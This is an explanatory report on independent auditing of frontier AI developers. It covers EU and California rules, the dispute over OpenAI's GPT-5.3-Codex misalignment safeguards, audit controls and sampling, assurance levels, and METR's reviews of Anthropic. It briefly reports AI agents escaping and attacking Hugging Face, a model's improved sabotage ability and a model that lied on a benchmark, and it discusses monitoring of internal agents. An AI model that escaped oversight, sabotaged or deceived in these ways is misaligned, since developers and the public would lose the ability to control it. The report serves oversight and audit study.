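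Companies published their third round of reports under the EU's Digital Services Act in late 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call them "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand". Their publication, Tech Policy Press, built a searchable library that lets an AI assistant find passages across companies and years and cite the page. The library makes the reports easier to use but cannot show whether the auditors did enough testing. Solarova and Pecher (2026) write that little is known about how effectively the audits verify compliance with the act's rules on algorithms.

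At least one frontier developer, OpenAI, will soon face these audits. In August 2026 the Commission listed ChatGPT as a very large search engine (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until the end of December 2026 to meet the additional duties (Telecompaper, *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*). An auditor will then examine ChatGPT's compliance with the act, but not whether OpenAI follows its own safety framework.

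### Voluntary promises that auditors must check

Article 37 also covers voluntary commitments. If a platform signs a code of conduct that the EU has recognised under the act, its auditor must check the commitments it made under the code as well as its legal duties. The company must give the auditor the text of the code, a detailed list of the commitments it accepted and any performance indicators that the signatories agreed on. The auditor therefore starts with much of the information that an auditor of the White House commitments would have had to work out.

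Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that two older voluntary codes, on hate speech and disinformation, came under this system in 2025. Seven of the largest platforms had signed the hate speech code. Five of them (Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Snapchat and YouTube) included results for the code in their 2025 audit reports. TikTok had not yet done so, and X did not report on each commitment separately. KPMG found broad compliance, but uneven results on removing content. The audits were due to start covering the disinformation code in the third round.

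The arrangement attaches consequences to a promise without forcing any company to make it. But companies can avoid the audit by promising less. X had already withdrawn from the disinformation code in 2023, and other companies could drop their more demanding commitments before an auditor tests them. A government that wants to audit AI companies' voluntary promises would therefore need to track which ones companies drop.

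### The EU's code for general-purpose AI

The EU took a different approach to AI developers in its AI Act, passed in 2024, which sets duties for companies that offer general-purpose models and stricter duties for those that offer the most capable models. Companies can show that they meet these duties by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

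The code requires signatories to fill in a standard form describing each model, keep it up to date, and retain earlier versions for ten years after the model's release. For the most capable models, they must also write a safety framework and, by the time they release each model, send a report on it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. In the report, the company explains what risks it considered, how it tested for them and why it judged the remaining risk acceptable. Companies must keep further records of the model's design, evaluations and safeguards, and give them to the AI Office on request.

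Signatories must also have independent outside evaluators test their most capable models. Exceptions include models similar to one already shown to be safe and companies that searched properly but could not find a qualified evaluator. These evaluators examine the model rather than the company, so their work does not show whether the company kept its promises.

The code requires signatories to review their own frameworks, including any failures to follow them, at least once a year and send the results to the AI Office. It does not require an outside auditor to confirm the review or give a public opinion on it. The Digital Services Act requires this of platforms' auditors, and Illinois now requires it for frontier developers.

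The AI Office has to do much of the checking itself. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model.

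The AI Office could use these powers to get better evidence than an auditor whom the company chose and paid. It can also compare reports from competing developers, which an auditor with one client cannot do. But it has to choose to use its powers, and New York's experience shows how little a law can achieve when the responsible agency rarely checks for violations. The public will also see less than it does from the platform audits, because companies need to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks.

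## A disputed launch, and how to check a company against its own safety framework

California's SB 53 lets frontier developers write their own safety frameworks, as the EU's code does, and requires the largest developers to follow them. An early test of the law came weeks after it took effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs computer code. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, alleged that OpenAI had launched the model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the requirement did not apply.

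### The clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to rating its models' abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model can reach a "High" threshold or, if its abilities are more dangerous, a "Critical" one. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The framework describes that rating in one row of a table.

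| Column | Entry for High capability in cybersecurity |
|---|---|
| Threshold | The model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks. |
| Risk | Attacks become more numerous. Also, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that could get around OpenAI's safeguards might undermine its control of all other risks. |
| Safeguards | Security controls, protection against misuse by customers, work on cyberdefence, and the disputed clause, which requires safeguards "meeting High standard against misalignment", with examples in an appendix, "for large-scale internal deployment" |

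A misaligned model acts against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them, sabotaging their research or escaping their control. The clause concerns use inside the company, where staff may give a model access to sensitive systems. OpenAI did have safeguards against misuse by customers, including automatic monitoring of conversations.

OpenAI explained its position in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report it published with the model. It said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy. The framework defines this as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough to cause severe harm. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

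The Midas Project read the safeguards column literally, so a High rating was enough to trigger the clause. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, also thought the wording was clear, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). An earlier reading is more useful because its author had no stake in the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an AI Lab Watch blog post from April 2025, when the framework came out, listed misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment among the consequences of a High cybersecurity rating, but qualified this with "probably".

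### Which reading fits the text

The framework gives some support to OpenAI's reading. It matches safeguards to risks, and the only misalignment risk in that row involves long-range autonomy. If a model lacks that autonomy, the safeguards might have no risk to address.

However, the clause has its own condition, large-scale internal deployment, and does not mention autonomy. Another table in the framework already calls for a safeguards report on misalignment when a model combines long-range autonomy with a High rating in any area. If OpenAI's reading is right, the cybersecurity clause adds very little to that requirement. The Midas Project's reading is more natural, though the text does not rule out OpenAI's.

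The two readings differ mainly in what they require when nobody is sure whether a model can act autonomously. Under the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI needs the safeguards unless it can show that the model lacks autonomy, while under OpenAI's reading it needs them only once it finds that the model has autonomy. OpenAI could have satisfied even the stricter reading with good evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy. The appendix cited in the clause lists several ways to show that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm, and one is to show through tests that the model cannot act autonomously.

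OpenAI was unsure about the model's long-range autonomy. It acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for this and relied on substitutes, such as a public benchmark of command-line tasks. When it had a similar doubt about cybersecurity, it did the opposite and treated the model as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

The other evidence in the card is mixed. US government testers saw the model still making progress on hard cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found it better at sabotage than earlier models and warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model can't do. But Apollo also found low rates of covert deception, and the model solved none of the challenges in another firm's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

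A company in this position has a strong incentive to conclude that a model falls short of a threshold. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article from the Midas Project, Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original framework, describing "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions because of this pressure.

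### What SB 53 makes binding

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, puts its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

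The law specifies which subjects a framework must cover but leaves most of the substance to the company. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, told Nolan that this sets a low minimum standard, since a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed. That freedom makes an unexplained departure from the plan harder to excuse.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk or whether it follows its framework. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. According to the law firm Steptoe, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

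OpenAI might have broken its framework without misleading anyone. It published its narrower reading of the clause in the system card and admitted there that its internal monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. A careful reader would have known what OpenAI had and had not done. A spokesperson also told Nolan that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance", a statement that would probably qualify for the good-faith exemption if the company had always understood the clause narrowly.

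Drafts and emails from early 2025 could show how OpenAI's staff understood the clause. Without them, OpenAI's explanation is a management assertion, made ten months later when the company needed the narrower reading. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by amending the clause before the launch, since SB 53 allows a company to change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

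### What has happened since

Attorney General Bonta does not appear to have announced any finding about GPT-5.3-Codex. In February his office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

In May OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it now uses as its official framework under SB 53. The new framework does not repeat the disputed clause. It commits the company to "appropriate" safety measures and describes most of its risk levels for loss of control as exploratory. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework to manage the most serious risks, including through practices that go beyond what the law requires. If OpenAI broke the disputed clause today, it might not violate the duty to follow its official framework, although the ban on misleading statements could still apply.

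Anthropic also has a separate compliance document for SB 53, and Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than the company's voluntary policy. Gallagher objects that an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance because the document is so easy to satisfy. Making a framework legally binding gives a company a reason to put less in it, much as the law on puffery encourages vague advertising.

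The danger behind the disputed clause became more concrete in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped and attacked Hugging Face. The next month, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools, and that it needed a broader approach than the current Preparedness Framework. These events do not settle what the clause required in February. OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

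The Midas Project made a second accusation in September, after OpenAI released its Astra models. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so. This claim should be easier to check than the February allegation, because outsiders can see whether OpenAI has published an assessment.

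At the end of September, Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The office's November lawsuit alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). If the case reaches the stage where each side must hand over documents, it may reveal more about OpenAI's internal safeguards than the argument over the system card did.

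### Choosing a reviewer

Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex before a model's release. A company could hire someone to do this. Homewood and colleagues examine how, and rate six kinds of firm on five qualities.

| Reviewer | AI expertise | Risk management | Compliance reviews | Public reputation | Handling secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
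| Big Four accounting firms | Low | High | High | High | High |
| AI evaluation firms | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Consulting firms | Low | High | Low | Medium | High |
| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit firms | Low | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |

No kind of firm rates high on both AI expertise and compliance reviews, and a review of GPT-5.3-Codex would have needed both. An accountant could establish whether OpenAI's staff approved a report before a certain date, but judging whether a command-line benchmark is a fair substitute for a test of long-range autonomy requires a professional model evaluator.

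Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest combinations, such as a Big Four firm that hires an evaluation firm as a subcontractor, but each firm may blame the other for a missed problem. Law firms are good at interviewing witnesses, and legal privilege can keep their findings confidential. Confidentiality may encourage a company to be frank, but it makes the findings less useful for reassuring the public, as the privilege exception in Facebook's order suggests.

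### Evidence, and three ways to judge it

The public dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex has relied almost entirely on what Homewood and colleagues call structural sources, in this case the published framework and the system card. These show that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and that the company's leadership makes the final decision.

Procedural sources would include the reports that staff gave the group before the launch, and the group's decision and reasons, which OpenAI promises in its framework to document. Operational sources would include interviews with the clause's drafters about what they meant. Technical sources, such as test results and monitoring logs, would show what the model could do and how closely anyone was watching it.

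The reviewer then needs a way to turn this evidence into a verdict, and the paper describes three:

- **Grade the text directly.** The reviewer marks each commitment as, for example, compliant, partly compliant or noncompliant. This is cheap and easy to follow, but a reviewer who graded the disputed clause would have to choose a reading first, and the choice would largely decide the grade.
- **Turn the text into controls.** The company, or a firm it hires, breaks each commitment into specific steps before the review, and the reviewer tests whether staff carried them out. This takes more work and can make it harder to adapt to new risks.
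- **Grade the maturity of the process.** The reviewer places each process on a scale, typically with five levels. If a company has promised to forecast when its models will reach dangerous thresholds, the lowest level means it makes few forecasts or none. At the third level, a common target, it follows a full written procedure consistently and uses the forecasts in its decisions.

A maturity grade could have shown that OpenAI had no settled way of measuring autonomy, but not whether it followed the clause for a particular model. Homewood and colleagues think maturity grading probably goes further than a compliance review needs to, and they use controls in their two more demanding packages.

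| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four and evaluation firm | Big Four and several kinds of expert |
| Sources | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four tiers |
| Assessment | Grade the text directly | A few controls | A detailed set of controls |
| Disclosure | A statement that the review took place | Overall result to the public, summary to governments and major customers | Summary to the public, detailed results to governments and major customers |
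| If the company falls short | No delay to its plans | Delay some actions until it complies in a few key areas | Delay some actions until it complies in more key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Companies can mix the packages, within limits. Detailed controls are of little use to a reviewer who will see only structural sources, because those sources rarely show whether anyone carried out the controls.

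The review timing in all three packages is poorly suited to a clause like OpenAI's. An annual review in December would have examined the February launch ten months after it happened. Homewood and colleagues also consider reviews triggered by an event, such as a planned release, but they leave these out of the packages and expect companies to resist reviews that could delay a launch. A review triggered by a planned release is more useful for a commitment that falls due when deployment begins, because it could find a missing safeguard before the model is in use.

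### Turning the disputed clause into controls

The reviewer starts with an objective, a plain statement of what the clause should achieve. One possible objective is "OpenAI does not put a model it treats as High in cybersecurity into large-scale internal use until it has good evidence that the model could not cause severe harm by acting against its developers' intentions." Five controls could support this objective. The answers in the last column use only public evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex.

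| Control | Document that would prove it | Was it in place? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has defined "large-scale internal deployment" and lists every model that qualifies. | The dated definition and list | Unknown. The framework gives no definition. |
| Before such use began, staff tested the model's autonomy against a threshold they had already set. | The test plan, and dated results for that exact version | No. OpenAI had no robust tests or thresholds. |
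| Before such use began, the Safety Advisory Group recorded whether the clause applied, and why. | The signed and dated decision | Unknown. A spokesperson said the group had confirmed the lack of autonomy, but not when. |
| Unless the tests ruled out long-range autonomy, staff completed a safeguards report on misalignment before such use began. | The report and its approval | Probably not. OpenAI considered its monitoring inadequate for such a report. |
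| Monitoring covered all of the model's internal use with tools. | A list of runs, matched to the monitoring logs | Unclear. It covered internal use of Codex through standard software. |

The fourth control follows the Midas Project's reading. To follow OpenAI's, the company would replace "unless the tests ruled out" with "if the tests found". Whether OpenAI needed the safeguards report depends on this wording, so the company and its reviewer should agree on it before anyone knows the test results.

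A "no" answer on one control does not prove a breach. OpenAI never promised to set a threshold for long-range autonomy, so the second control goes beyond what its framework requires. But OpenAI's defence depends on the model lacking autonomy, and without a proper test OpenAI could not show convincingly that the model was exempt under its own reading of the framework.

Even when a threshold is precise, a company can dispute which models it covers. Gallagher reports that xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on the MASK benchmark. A week after publishing the framework, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the threshold did not apply to coding models. A control therefore has to specify which models it covers. The test results also need to include the exact model version, because a company may otherwise rely on tests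 of an earlier one.

A company that helps write the controls may leave out an important danger. PwC ran the same risk in its reviews of Facebook. The reviewer should therefore check whether the controls together would achieve the objective, and report it if they would not.

In its August post, OpenAI described monitoring rules that would be much easier to turn into controls. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the teams on duty have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. A reviewer can check both steps by comparing the times in the logs.

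### How many records to check

A reviewer can read every important document about a single launch, but monitoring may produce thousands of records, so the reviewer has to sample them.

Suppose staff mishandled a fraction *d* of the alerts. Auditors call *d* the deviation rate. The chance that staff handled a randomly chosen alert correctly is 1 − *d*, and for all *n* alerts in a random sample it is (1 − *d*)^*n*. The sample therefore contains at least one mishandled alert with probability 1 − (1 − *d*)^*n*. If the deviation rate is 5% and the reviewer checks 59 alerts, this probability is 1 − 0.95^59, or about 95%.

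| Deviation rate | Records needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one deviation |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The formula assumes that the sample is a small part of a large collection. With only 100 alerts, five of them mishandled, a sample of 45 would be enough.

Finding no deviations in 59 records is good evidence that the deviation rate is below 5%, but not that it is zero. If staff had mishandled 1% of the alerts, a sample of 59 would miss every mishandled alert more than half the time. If the reviewer finds one deviation in 59, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 8%. To allow for one deviation and still be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, the reviewer would have to plan a sample of 93.

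Random sampling is a poor way to look for a single disastrous mistake. If staff ignored one serious alert out of 10,000, a sample of 59 would have about a 0.6% chance of including it. The reviewer should read all of the most serious alerts and sample only the rest.

The reviewer, not the company, must choose the sample. To check whether monitoring covered every run, the reviewer would draw the sample from the scheduler's list of runs rather than from the alerts, because an unmonitored run produces no alerts.

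### Leaks, costs, false results and silence

Companies worry that reviewers will leak secrets or store them carelessly. Homewood and colleagues suggest vetting reviewers, logging every file they open and having reviewers read the most sensitive documents in a secure room. They also note that AI companies already let outside auditors check their security. The objection is weak for the five controls above because the reviewer can check them without handling a model's weights. The monitoring logs are more sensitive because they could reveal unreleased research, but the reviewer could examine a sample of them on the company's premises.

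A review also costs money and takes time from engineers, managers and lawyers. Some of this burden is the same for a company of any size, so it is hardest on small developers. A company can reduce the burden by appointing one person to deal with the reviewer and by checking its own compliance first. The fees are unlikely to be a problem for a company large enough to face SB 53's main duties. A delayed launch could cost it far more, which helps explain why a company might prefer an annual review to one before each release.

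A reviewer might also clear a company that broke its framework, particularly if the reviewer wants to keep a large client or sells it other services. Homewood and colleagues recommend giving reviewers enough information, using more than one reviewer, and avoiding firms that do other paid work for the company. They add that reviewers have reputations to protect, but PwC's favourable report on Facebook shows that a good reputation is not enough. Having a regulator approve the reviewer, as the FTC later did with Facebook, would help more.

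A reviewer may also wrongly accuse a company that kept its promise, but outsiders who see only public documents are more likely to make that mistake. If OpenAI had a dated record from 2025 showing that it always meant the clause narrowly, an independent reviewer could have confirmed that meaning without publishing the record.

Staff may hold back what they know because they fear for their jobs, doubt that speaking up will change anything, or worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement. The company may also have reason to discourage frankness, because a review showing that it knew of a danger and did nothing could be used against it in court. Homewood and colleagues suggest anonymous surveys, private interviews and clear instructions about what staff may tell the reviewer. Dated records also help, because with them the reviewer relies less on what people are willing to say.

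According to Latham & Watkins, SB 53 prohibits retaliation against employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents if they report violations of the law or substantial dangers to public safety. They can report to the attorney general or federal regulators, among others. An engineer who works on something else may not be covered, and it is less clear whether the law protects an employee who speaks only to a reviewer the company has hired.

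## Levels of assurance, and METR's reviews of Anthropic

Two reviewers can test a company against the same controls and still deserve very different amounts of trust. One might spend a week reading documents the company chose, while the other spends three months with its staff and logs. If both report that they found no breach, readers need a way to judge how much to trust each finding. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has since examined Anthropic more closely than outsiders can usually examine a developer, so its reviews are a good case for trying out the scale.

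### What a frontier AI audit would cover

Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, founded and runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies. He and his co-authors, who came from more than 20 organisations and included three people who worked at METR, define frontier AI auditing as outsiders with "deep, secure access to non-public information" verifying a developer's claims about safety and security, and judging its systems and conduct by the relevant standards. Such an audit would combine a compliance review with an adequacy review.

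It would cover deliberate misuse of AI systems, unintended behaviour by the systems themselves, theft of or tampering with models and data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. It would also cover the whole company, including models that only its own staff use, because a model can do damage without being released, for example if it writes code for the company's own servers.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to write down the assumptions behind each conclusion and to treat the conclusion as expired once any of those assumptions stops being true. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as governance, at regular intervals, review major releases and serious incidents as they happened, and use software to monitor whatever changes daily.

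### The four levels

The scale starts with time-limited audits of particular systems and ends with continuous checking that could withstand a company's attempts to deceive.

| Level | How the auditor works | What a reader may conclude | Who should have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | A particular system has certain properties, if the company's information was accurate | Every frontier developer, as a baseline |
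| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the company as a whole | The finding holds for risks across the company, and depends less on its word | The developers closest to the state of the art, as a near-term goal |
| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and examines the full range of systems, processes and risks | The finding depends on few untested assumptions | Nobody yet |
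| AAL-4 | Has evidence that would expose any deception large enough to matter | The company did not deceive the auditor about anything material | Nobody yet |

The reasons for making AAL-1 the baseline are mostly practical. The paper calls it the peak of current practice, so some companies and evaluators already know how to do it, and a higher baseline would need more qualified auditors than exist. The baseline would apply to any developer whose models are no more than a year behind the best. AAL-2 is meant for the few companies with the most advanced models, which today include Anthropic.

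Brundage and colleagues think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally. A major reason is that nearly all the evidence comes from systems the company controls. An auditor can compare a scheduler's logs with cloud invoices, but a company determined to deceive could train a model on chips that appear in neither. It could also show the auditor one version of a model and use another. To rule out both, an auditor would need logs that nobody can alter, a way to confirm that the model under test is the one in use, and an account of every chip.

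Auditors also need ways to draw conclusions from data too sensitive for them to see. The paper suggests that AI systems could summarise or analyse such data for them, and it recommends that companies and funders pay for research and early trials.

### Anthropic's promise of outside review

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In version 2.0, from October 2024, it promised to commission an outside compliance review about once a year to check whether it had followed the policy's main procedures.

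Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, a revision that took effect in February 2026, instead puts its provisions on external review in the part about Risk Reports, the documents in which the company explains how dangerous its models are. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by the person who led the revision, lists "the move toward external review" among the revision's attractions.

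According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic must have an independent third party review a Risk Report only if the model is "highly capable", which GovAI calls a very high bar, and Anthropic deems the report "significantly redacted". The redaction condition makes some sense, since outsiders have less need of a reviewer when they can read the evidence themselves. But because Anthropic judges whether its own redactions are significant, outsiders who see a report without a review can't tell whether the company broke its promise or decided that the conditions did not apply. Cornell's researchers had the same problem with New York's employers.

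Version 3.2, from April 2026, partly addressed this by giving Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects members of the company's board, the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust had not requested a review for the Risk Report of August 2026. Mowshowitz thought the Trust should request one next time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has sections on choosing reviewers, their access and what a review must contain.

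### The reviews that took place

Outside reviews of Anthropic did happen, and apparently more often than the policy required. METR keeps a dated list of its publications, which includes these:

| Published | What METR examined | What METR had to work with |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | A pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Redacted and unredacted drafts, and other material |
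| March 2026 | A similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report, and other material |
| March 2026 | Anthropic's monitoring of AI agents used inside the company | Three weeks in which one METR employee attacked part of the system |
| May 2026 | The section on automated research in the February Risk Report | The report, and some non-public material |
| October 2026 | The section on misalignment in the August Risk Report | Anthropic's internal version of the report, and nothing else |
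| November 2026 | The section on automated research in the August Risk Report, and the pace of Anthropic's research | About eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff |

METR also tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and included Anthropic in a pilot study of AI agents at four companies. None of this was the annual procedural review that Anthropic promised in 2024. METR mostly examined whether Anthropic's arguments about risk were sound, and a company can argue soundly about risk while skipping steps in its own policy. METR's list includes no procedural review, though another firm could have done one.

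The May review shows how much an outsider can contribute even when it agrees with the company. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but only because of evidence beyond Anthropic's report, such as METR's own tests of the model. It found the evidence in the report inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, which METR criticised for its small sample, wording and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

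It also criticized Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research well before it could do all the research alone. By the autumn, this had become the main question.

The terms of these reviews varied. For the misalignment review in October, Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight" and report that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but less so about vetoes in general, because readers would never see such a statement from a review that a company had blocked.

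Anthropic then widened METR's access, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access like an employee's. It also wrote that evaluators need expertise and independence, which includes owning no shares in the company they examine. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, and that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. They are embedded assessors, meaning outside evaluators who work inside a company for a period with agreed access.

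### How fast Anthropic's research was moving

On November 5, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI doing the research.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff put in the work of about two and a half full-time people between August 12 and October 29, and held about 15 interviews. They saw figures on training, computing power and headcount; test scores for unreleased Anthropic models; and the company's forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, as it has from other companies it works with.

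METR's public estimate is based on an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, and METR found that the scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

If Anthropic underestimated its earlier models' abilities, the ratio would be too high. Suppose, using invented scores, that its best score rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points in the year after, a ratio of 1.9. If the true earlier rate was 13.6 points a year, the ratio would be only 1.4. This could have happened, because METR did get 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are. Across all the analyses METR tried, the ratio ranged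 from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times. It limited this conclusion to "well-specified tasks", which software or a language model can grade. Progress on messier work may have been slower. The Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) mentions some disagreement within METR's team.

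METR was confident that growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, though other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. It also found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of chips or data, holding Anthropic back.

The estimate would have been lower without access to unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the company's rate of progress had barely changed, apart from a single jump. This is an example of the abstraction error and a good reason to audit a company rather than its products.

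### The August report, and the threshold

Anthropic's policy has an early-warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration, which Anthropic would reach when AI doubles the pace at which its models improve. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on changes to this threshold since the previous report, so an auditor would need to check which wording applied on which date.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the text the public read in August with the private version METR saw. In the public text, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From one set of figures in the private version, METR calculated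 a speedup factor of 1.97.

Since 1.97 is less than 2, the public sentence may have been literally true. But readers would have taken it to mean that Anthropic was safely below its threshold, when Anthropic thought it might have passed it. METR wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". No outsider could have discovered this from the public report alone, and the discovery is the clearest example so far of the benefit of letting a reviewer compare a company's public and private statements.

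In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the report's main conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Those models were 16 weeks old when METR published the review. If the pace of progress had doubled, those 16 weeks brought as much progress as 32 weeks used to.

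Five days later, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces how the wording changed in the documents for its share sale. In an earlier amendment, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the amendment of November 10, it said it had done so, basing this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before, in its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the safety report is about one model and the amendment is about where the company's research is heading.

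An auditor would find this hard to test. They could check past models' scores against records, but an expectation about future models is a management assertion unless the company keeps the forecast, its date and the reasoning behind it. The exact definition also matters when the estimate is so close to the threshold. If the pace had doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its old level, which is below the threshold on a strict reading that counts only AI's contribution.

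METR's report may have prompted the declaration, but the dates alone do not prove it. Either way, where Anthropic made the declaration matters, because investors can sue over a false statement in that kind of document much more easily than over one in a Risk Report.

### Redacted evidence

METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

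Earlier reviews had not had this problem. Jurkovic and colleagues lost no information to redaction. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the study of four companies, METR wrote that nothing important to its conclusions had been redacted except where explicitly noted.

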